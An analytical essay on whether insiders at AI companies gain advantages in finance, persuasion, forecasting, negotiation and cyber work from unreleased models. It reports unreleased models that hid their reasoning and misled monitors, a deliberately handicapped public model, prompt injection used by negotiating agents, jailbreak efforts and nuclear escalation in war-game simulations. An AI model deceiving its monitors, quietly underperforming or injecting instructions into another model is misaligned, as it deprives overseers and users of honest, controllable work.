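*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this test to AI agents. Six models from four companies traded 56 large US shares through a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every five trading days, each agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines and could then buy or sell. Wang's version of the formula also removed the returns from three common investing styles, such as buying recent winners. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha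 was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Simple trend-following rule | Average return of each model's agents | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

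The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they had less money in shares. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, while an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th.

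Reading the news, where language models ought to have an edge, did not improve their trading returns. The five models that traded regularly preferred shares with favorable headlines, but when Wang removed the headlines from two of the models, or gave them headlines about the wrong company, their returns were not measurably worse. Other traders had already reacted, and an hour after a headline appeared, its remaining effect on the price was too small to detect.

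Many earlier studies reported that AI agents beat the market, but Wang found two errors that can produce this result. One is matching news to prices by date alone, which lets an agent trading at the 4 p.m. close use headlines published that evening. A simple rule for trading on earnings news gained 0.32% per trade with this error but lost 0.07% with the correct times. The other error is testing a model on years covered by its training data. GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, guessed how shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements.

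Noise also limits Wang's test. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. The error shrinks with the square root of time, so distinguishing a true alpha of 3 points a year from zero, at the usual two standard errors, would take (2 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 23 years. The average over all runs is more informative, but it covers small and mid-size models that were given at most three headlines per company. A frontier model with its own research tools and private data might do better.

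### Whether better models trade better

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared 21 models over 50 trading days in late 2025, using live prices so that no model could have read about the outcome. The models divided simulated money among 15 US stocks and, separately, among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events. The paper then compared returns with each model's score on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rank correlation was close to zero for stocks (0.054) and negative for Polymarket (−0.38).

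With 21 models, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.43 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the negative figure doesn't show that better models bet worse. The trading wasn't entirely random, because the Polymarket returns fell by about two percentage points when Yu and colleagues recalculated them as if each model had acted several days late. GPT-4.1 earned the highest stock return, 6.25%, but lost a third of its money on Polymarket, so its skill or luck in one market did not carry over to the other.

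The software around a model may matter more than the model. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng et al., 2025) tested four agent designs, each with five models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months. Some designs kept a memory of past trades, and others divided the work among simulated analysts and managers. Changing the design affected the results more than changing the model did. One agent using GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% on Tesla shares. Holding the shares throughout would have gained 46.9%, with somewhat larger swings in value.

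The largest record of AI agents in actual use, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), comes from a company that runs them. It describes two fleets that operated between February and August. In the first, agents traded joke coins for 21 days with real cryptocurrency that users had put into 3,505 accounts. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, though a fee of 2.3% on every trade would have caused many human traders to lose money too. The second fleet had several hundred agents over its lifetime and mostly used simulated accounts with live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Even without fees, the fleet would have lost about $148,000 by late July.

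The agents made obvious mistakes. They typically took positions five times as large as the money behind them, whether the market was calm or volatile. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within a day, but the agents closed nearly half of those at a loss. Their choice of coins also depended partly on the screen's layout. The screen listed the three fastest-rising coins, and the agents were 1.75 times as likely to pick the third as the fourth, which was not listed.

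Most of these agents ran on inexpensive Chinese Qwen models, so Barton and colleagues also tested whether stronger models would have done better. They replayed 416 recorded situations with three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available. The average shortfall was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three. The whole exercise cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with one of the Qwen models.

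This comparison is the closest to a direct measurement of conversion in trading, and any difference was too small to detect. It covers short-term cryptocurrency trading from a fixed set of information, which gives a clever model little room to use its ability. The operators also had trouble trusting their results. Two groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, and the company retracted three earlier findings that had seemed to show an edge.

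### Research behind the trades

Even a model that trades badly could help successful traders with their research. The signals behind a fund like Medallion come from research, much of which is mathematics and programming, and models are very good at both. In March, Mannix (2026) reported in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that progress in mathematics had made it plausible for models to help with this research. Man Group, a large investment firm, said in 2025 that its AlphaGPT system could propose trading signals, write the code for them and test them on past data, and that some of these signals had passed the same review as its human researchers' ideas.

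If an AI model does the research ten times as fast, a firm can test ten times as many ideas, but it still has only one history of prices to test them on. The advantage should therefore be largest where data are plentiful, as in trades that last seconds, and smallest in five-year economic forecasts. Firms that find a good signal have a strong incentive to keep it secret, so the published evidence probably understates what AI contributes.

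The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested models on the reading that investors do before making a decision, such as judging whether financial news matters to executives or whether a central bank document points to a change in interest rates. According to a Russian news report from July, *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the GPT, Claude and Gemini models were right only about half the time with ordinary instructions. With more elaborate instructions, the best commercial model reached 78.2% accuracy. An open Qwen model that the researchers had tuned on expert judgments reached 84.7%, at about a fourteenth of the computing cost.

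The tuned model therefore made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best general one. Bridgewater and Thinking Machines designed and graded the test themselves, and it measured agreement with Bridgewater's experts, which may not translate into profit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an AI company's insiders could easily beat established financial firms. Besides a model, this result required labels from experienced investors, which Bridgewater had and the developers of the larger models lacked.

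### Situational Awareness

Insiders at an AI company also know where AI is going, which investors would like to know. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former insider, has made a very large bet on that knowledge. He worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems far more capable than people until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes that account, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. That year he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted very rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund with the same name. The fund began with about $225 million, according to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026).

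Aschenbrenner had never been a trader. He believed AI would require vastly more chips, memory, data centers and power stations. Fortune (2026) reported in March that his fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that the fund was betting more on electricity and computing capacity than on the companies that build models. This strategy worked for a while. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and reached $45 billion in assets, with eight employees.

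Much of that growth came from borrowed money. An investor who puts up $1 and borrows $3 to buy $4 of shares doubles her money if they rise by 25% and loses all of it if they fall by 25%. In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30%. Roytburg (2026) retells the Wall Street Journal's account of what followed in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that those shares would fall, because they expected Aschenbrenner to have to sell. His banks demanded more collateral, and he sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. On July 30, the investment firm Citadel bought most of his publicly traded shares for over 10% less than their market value. Semafor confirmed the sale with its own sources.

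The fund lost 67% in July and had about $10 billion left. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to an investor letter cited in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures are consistent with a 439% gain in the first half, which would have turned $1 into $5.39 before the 65% loss reduced it to $1.89.

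It is hard to say how much of the gain was alpha. Anyone who borrows heavily to buy AI shares will make large gains in an AI boom, and those gains count as exposure in the formula above. But Aschenbrenner chose the exposure early, when few investors wanted so much of it, and that took judgment. His view of the industry also held up better than his portfolio. Duprey notes that profit at the memory-chip maker SK Hynix rose by 632% and revenue at Nebius, which rents out computing power, rose by 571%, yet both companies' shares fell by between a quarter and a half in a month. A share price already reflects what other investors expect, so an accurate forecast about a company makes money only if it is more accurate than theirs.

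Other experienced investors also misjudged the fund. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jane Street, a trading firm known for its mathematical methods, had lost money on its stake in Situational Awareness. By the end of September the fund had bought back into AI, including a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company whose shares fell 58% in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held the shares by then.

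The reports do not mention any access to an unreleased model. In November the fund was paying Anthropic $18 million a year for Claude, which it used to help pick stocks. Any rival could have bought the same service, so the case tests what an insider's knowledge of AI is worth. That knowledge was worth a great deal while other investors were coming around to the same view, and much less once rivals could see the fund's positions and debts. Aschenbrenner had also published his reasoning, whereas Medallion's managers keep theirs secret.

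### Changing people's minds

Persuasion has noisy feedback too, but researchers can average out some of the noise by recruiting enough people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in Britain and had 19 models try to change their opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had argued with a model to a control group.

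Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a mass of text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points estimated for a hundredfold increase in training computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In their most effective method, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies tended to change minds, then picked the best of several candidate replies at each turn. This kind of training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and it made a small open model that runs on an ordinary computer about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Better instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual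 added less than a point. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and got more of them wrong.

These results suggest that a larger unreleased model would give an insider only a small lead in persuasion. The scarce input is data on which arguments changed whose mind, and a determined rival can collect it with an open model and money to pay volunteers. But an AI company that trained its best model for persuasion would presumably gain from both the model's size and the training. Nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model.

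In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with seven newer models and 19,145 participants, and found the models more persuasive than the advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to use plenty of information, which had worked best in Britain, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made the GPT models considerably less so.

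Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is a small shift, but Lin and colleagues estimated that it was around four times the effect of typical advertisements in the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, the effects were closer to 10 points.

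All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, but voters can ignore a chatbot, so the bottleneck is getting them to talk to one. If a campaign in a country with 10 million voters persuades 1% of them to have a conversation, and 3% of those people change their vote, it gains 3,000 votes, or 0.03% of the total. The 2025 framework paper estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for conventional methods, but that conventional campaigns could reach far more people. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users doesn't face the same bottleneck.

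The experiments also had nobody arguing the other side. In a real election, opponents would respond, possibly with the same model, and two equally good persuaders might largely cancel each other out. The results also provide little evidence about the conversations that would matter most to someone seeking power, which are with ministers, generals and boards of directors. These people have their own advisers and interests, and researchers cannot recruit them on the scale of these experiments, which had 76,977 participants.

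### Forecasts

Strategy means choosing what to do when the outcome depends on other people's choices. It is harder to test than finance or persuasion because nobody can repeat a war or a merger with different advisers. Researchers instead measure parts of strategy, and forecasting is the part they can score most clearly.

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the forecaster's error, while the first is due to chance and can't be reduced by any forecaster.

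ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional record of predicting events. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters had known the true probabilities, the gap of 0.02 would mean the model was typically off by √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

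Systems built around the models reached the level of superforecasters sooner than the models alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that Bridgewater's system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searched the news, made several separate forecasts, reconciled them and corrected for the models' known biases. A system from the British start-up Mantic competed against hundreds of people in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, coming eighth in the summer of 2025 and fourth in the autumn. Models without such additions did much worse when money was at stake, even simulated money. In Yu and colleagues' Polymarket test, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and four lost more than half of what they started with.

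Matching the best individuals is easier than beating a market, because the price already reflects the forecasts of many informed people. Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets, but averaging its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the price didn't, and a trader could in principle profit from that. This may be the best public sign that a general model can contribute to alpha. Bridgewater, a hedge fund, built the system on models developed by others.

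Better forecasts would help decision-makers, but forecasting tournaments supply clearly worded questions with deadlines, while a strategist first has to notice which question matters. She also has to predict what would happen under each option, and because she sees only the result of the one she chooses, nobody can score her forecasts about the others.

### Bargaining and simulated crises

Negotiation tests, unlike forecasting tests, include an opponent. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues at MIT invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better overall than cold ones, and dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some contestants used tactics that would make no sense against a person, such as inserting text that the other side's model would treat as an instruction.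 This advantage will probably last only until the other side's developer blocks the tactic.

Anthropic tried something closer to real bargaining in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals together worth just over $4,000. Some employees were represented by Claude Opus, the company's strongest public model at the time, and others by the smaller Claude Haiku. Those with Opus got better prices, and those with Haiku did not seem to notice that they were worse off.

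That is direct evidence of conversion, and a little unsettling, because someone who doesn't know they are losing has no reason to adapt. But the employees had left the whole negotiation to their agents, and the goods were worth about $20 each. A supplier or a foreign ministry would have people watching, other offers to compare and the option of walking away. A better negotiator can get a larger share of the available gains, but the size of those gains depends on what each side has.

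Simulated crises have produced the most alarming results, though these may also be the least informative. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games against one another. The models' play included bluffing and reasoning about their opponents' beliefs and their own reputations. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way.

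Payne's games are good evidence that models can reason about an adversary, but much weaker evidence about who would win. GPT-5.2 was passive and did badly in open-ended games, but became far more aggressive and usually won when the game had a deadline, so a general who relied on it would need to know which kind of situation he was in. The simulations had no real casualties, and a model trained on many war stories may simply be continuing one. With 21 games and three models, a few different outcomes would have changed the ranking.

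Human players provide a check on such games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts with earlier OpenAI models in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but they differed on particular actions, and the models' behavior changed with their instructions. Agreement with the experts does not show that a decision is right, because the experts had never fought such a war.

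Few trials have tested AI on real decisions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of several hundred small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based mentor they could ask for advice over WhatsApp. On average, it made no detectable difference to their sales and profits. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups received advice of similar quality, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems, and the successful ones may have been better at choosing which advice to follow.

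GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice. But who asked the questions and made the final choice affected the result more than access to the model did. The owners could also see their accounts each month, whereas a chief executive who asks an unreleased model how to outmaneuver a rival may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

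## What can insiders use that outsiders cannot?

The experiments on finance, persuasion and strategy don't show how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. People usually measure this gap by how many months outsiders have to wait for an equally good model. But the same number of months can mean a large or small difference in capability, because AI improves faster at some times than at others.

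### How far ahead unreleased models are

Every public model starts as an internal one. Staff spend weeks or months testing it, training it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run, and they can use it for their own work in the meantime. In early 2026, unreleased models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, an advocacy group founded by former Trump administration officials, wants companies to disclose their internal models to the government. *Under the Radar* gives no source or calculation for the figure.

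*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, gives a similar number for a different quantity. Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guessed that a job inside an AI company would be as useful to him as learning everything he hears about AI 2.5 months early. Company staff he asked informally gave similar answers. He was estimating what private information is worth for making AI safe, and he deliberately left out the benefit of working with the newest models, so his figure doesn't confirm the institute's.

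The gap between insiders' and outsiders' access has varied widely between models. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for 10 months. It announced the next one, o3, four months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The general public could not use a model of that strength until early June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff could. Counting from the first internal use somewhat overstates the lead, because staff often start with an unfinished version.

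A company's lead in capability can also grow while its lead in months stays the same. At the pace of 20 points in 14 months on Epoch AI's general index, a two-month lead equals about 3 points. If the company has since doubled its pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same two months equal about 6 points.

By November the gap seemed much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources gave no scores, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into months. But an unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the description credible.

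FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites two scores for unreleased OpenAI models. One model scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. Another completed 63.7% of a set of tasks called Ironclad, compared with 55.0% for Astra. The first result closes about 69% of the distance between Astra's score and a perfect one, while the second closes only about 19%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap between its released and unreleased models.

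Insiders may be unable to use all of this extra ability. Mills's sources said the strongest models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. This matters less for code, which an engineer can test, than for advice on a merger, which an executive would have good reason to distrust.

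Competition has tended to keep the gap small. Buck and Anders thought OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it had with GPT-4, because a rival would release one first. They expected this pressure to weaken if one company pulled well ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) had already argued that a company might then stop selling its best model because competitors could buy access and use it to speed up their own research.

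People at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though mainly for safety reasons. Under one proposal that Mills describes, the companies would sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the underlying model. Outsiders would benefit from the model's work, but the companies would decide what work it did. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

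### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, but Fable had additional safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request to Fable for links to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. More than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

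Anthropic at first handled requests about building frontier AI differently, having Fable answer them with deliberately reduced effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Developers were furious, and the company soon replaced the hidden handicap with a visible refusal or a switch to an Opus model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article still objects to the restriction because it hampers people who might compete with Anthropic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, and the restriction can serve that purpose while also hampering potential competitors.

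The figures of 5% of sessions and 0.03% of traffic don't measure how much the restrictions matter. Most people never ask a chatbot to break into a network or design a training run for a frontier model, but those tasks are central to the work of a professional hacker or a rival AI company.

The table compares access to Anthropic's models after the June launch and the change to the AI research safeguard.

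| Arena | Public | Approved partners | Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Opus 4.8 for flagged requests | Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards | Mythos 5 and newer unreleased models |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 for most requests | Full ability, for a small number of researchers | Full ability, used by in-house drug designers |
| Building frontier AI | Refusal or an Opus model for flagged requests | No special program announced | Full ability, used to build the next model |
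| Other software and engineering | Fable 5 at full strength | The same | The same, plus newer models |
| Finance, persuasion and strategy | Fable 5 at full strength | The same | The same, plus newer models |

In the last two rows, insiders are ahead only by the time it takes to release the next model. None of the new safeguards covered finance, for example. IMC, a trading firm that tried Fable 5 early, found that it did extremely well on nearly all of the firm's tests of trading analysis, and IMC's competitors could buy the same model. In the first three rows, the restrictions add to whatever lead the staff already have from newer models. In two of those arenas, cyber operations and AI research, a better model also leads quickly to better results. Anthropic withheld the abilities it considered most dangerous or most useful to rivals, so the gap between insiders and the public is widest where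 a lead is most valuable.

Users lost little in ordinary work from the switch to Opus 4.8, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, placed only four points behind Fable 5 on its general index. The difference is much greater in offensive cyber work. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests instead of passing them on, they kept Fable from making any progress on the company's test tasks.

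Anthropic's own experiments suggest how large the gap between insiders and outsiders was in biology. Its scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Most of the public's biology requests went to an Opus model, so the comparison comes close to measuring the advantage staff had over customers. The company's protein designers also reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Even a good hypothesis can fail in the laboratory, however, and Anthropic had advanced only some of them to experiments.

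This gap has since narrowed. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Much of the improvement was for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, so it may have helped professional virologists less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same basic arrangement in November. Both versions use the same underlying model, but everyone can use the safeguarded one, while organizations must apply for the other.

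Outsiders can also get around the restrictions with a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one that would work on any request to Fable 5 and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Outsiders can instead use an open-weight model, which people can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability in October. One of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

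An attacker without anyone's approval therefore has to choose between a better model that refuses and a worse one that doesn't. If staff are two months ahead of the closed models in Epoch's comparison, they are eight or nine months ahead of an attacker using the worse model, though the attacker will eventually have a model as capable as the one staff have now.

### How access changed in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, gave selected outside organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model the public couldn't use. The 11 launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations. By June, about 150 had received the model, according to TechSpot. They were supposed to use it for defense, by looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. After using up their free credits,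 they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves, were among the partners, so Anthropic shared this capability even with competitors.

Anthropic still decided which organizations could join the project and repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Organizations outside it had to wait for their suppliers to issue patches. In October, Anthropic moved the members into an expanded program with three levels of access, and qualifying security professionals can apply to it.

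The US government began to take part in these choices on June 2, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers could then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

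Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that they barred it from providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute attributes the decision to a demonstration that users could defeat Fable's safeguards. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable. For those four days, a few organizations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while the public could use neither model.

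*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, who disputed the security case for the ban. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest AI, with no law or oversight.

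These measures did much less about the models that staff use. The export-control letter reportedly named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors, and the America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 might have been free to use a better model. The executive order has a similar gap. Its 30-day period leads up to the date a developer plans to share a model with partners, and a model the company intends to keep to itself has no such date. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they don't have to.

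A government that delays public releases without slowing work inside the companies increases the insiders' lead. This is the central argument of AI Futures Notes, which recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It would even prefer companies to release the most advanced models before using them for AI research. Doing so would almost eliminate the gap where it matters most, but would also give rivals and criminals the model on the first day. AI Futures Notes concedes that public release speeds up competitors' research and may increase misuse in the short term, and it describes its view as tentative.

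The argument seems weakest for cyber operations. A delay of a few months gave Glasswing's members time to find and repair flaws, and those repairs protect people who have never used Mythos. A delay that also covers the model's other abilities, as the June ban did, is harder to defend, because the public lost a tool for ordinary engineering and office work while the companies kept theirs.

### Which insider?

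The insiders include a company, its chief executive, its engineers and the officials who test its models, and they hold very different parts of the advantage over outsiders.

An AI company has all of its own models and controls the computing power to run them. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux saw a competitive advantage in Astra before its release, but that advantage belonged to the company, not to him. In the meantime, some competitors depend on a rival's public models. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

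A company's legal duties mostly begin when it releases a model. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. Internal use gets less attention, but SB 53 also requires companies to report to California's emergency services office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that rules written for public release may miss the risks of internal use.

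An ordinary employee may have access to the same model as the chief executive. The America First Policy Institute asserts that employees typically have unrestricted access to the strongest models, although AI Futures Notes points out that a company may limit a model to one group of staff. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee also knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher doesn't, though only about the employee's own company.

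The difference in computing power is much greater. OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 of AI a day, which is tiny compared with the 10,000 agents the company ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. A researcher needs a manager's permission for anything on that scale, while a chief executive can order it. So an employee can use the model for many kinds of work but can't apply it at full scale in several fields.

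Employees also have little freedom to use the model for themselves. The company can log what they ask it, just as Anthropic keeps its business customers' exchanges with Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks. Someone who buys shares because of an unannounced release risks prosecution for insider trading. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The chief executive faces the same criminal laws and owes duties to the company and its shareholders, but the people who read the logs work for the chief executive. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive it distrusts, but only if it finds out what the chief executive is doing.

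Officials usually have the least access. Under the voluntary framework, the government may see a covered model a month before other outsiders do, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and limit what officials may do with the model. The government may see nothing from a company that never releases a model. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

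But officials have legal authority, which the companies lack. Lutnick took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's customers and foreign staff with a letter, and didn't need his own model to do it. Such authority also puts pressure on companies to accept voluntary arrangements. Less than two weeks after Lutnick sent the letter, which took Anthropic's best models off the market, he discussed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later, OpenAI restricted the model at the administration's request.

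## How could breadth multiply an insider's leverage?

People inside an AI company can set thousands of copies of its model to work in several arenas at once. A commerce secretary can't do that, though he can take the model off the market with a letter. Breadth multiplies the insiders' leverage only if leads in several arenas are worth more together than separately, since five modest leads might otherwise be worth only five times as much as one. They could be worth more together because a broad lead gives its holder a choice of arena, can improve every stage of a complicated job, reduces the number of people who have to cooperate, and may let a gain in one arena provide resources for an attempt in another.

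### A choice of arena

A Murano glassmaker could compete only in glass, even after Bohemian glassmakers had begun to beat him at it. An insider who is ahead in several arenas can fail in one and still be ahead in the others.

In a hypothetical case, an insider has an edge in five arenas, and each edge has a 20% chance of bringing an important success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 67%, compared with 20% for someone with a single edge.

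If all five succeed or fail together, the chance of any success stays at 20%. Edges that come from one model probably do tend to succeed or fail together. Poor judgment in the model would hurt both its trading and its negotiating, and a court order against the company could end every attempt at once. An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is no better than what rivals have, so that every edge fails, and that otherwise each edge has an independent 40% chance of success. Each edge still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is half of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 46%, which is more than double the chance with a single edge.

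The average number of successes is one in all these cases (five times 20%), and independence only spreads the successes more evenly. An insider whose edges succeed or fail together wins in all five arenas 20% of the time and in none the other 80%. With independent edges, the insider wins all five only about once in 3,000 tries. Independence therefore helps an insider who needs only one success but hurts one who needs all five.

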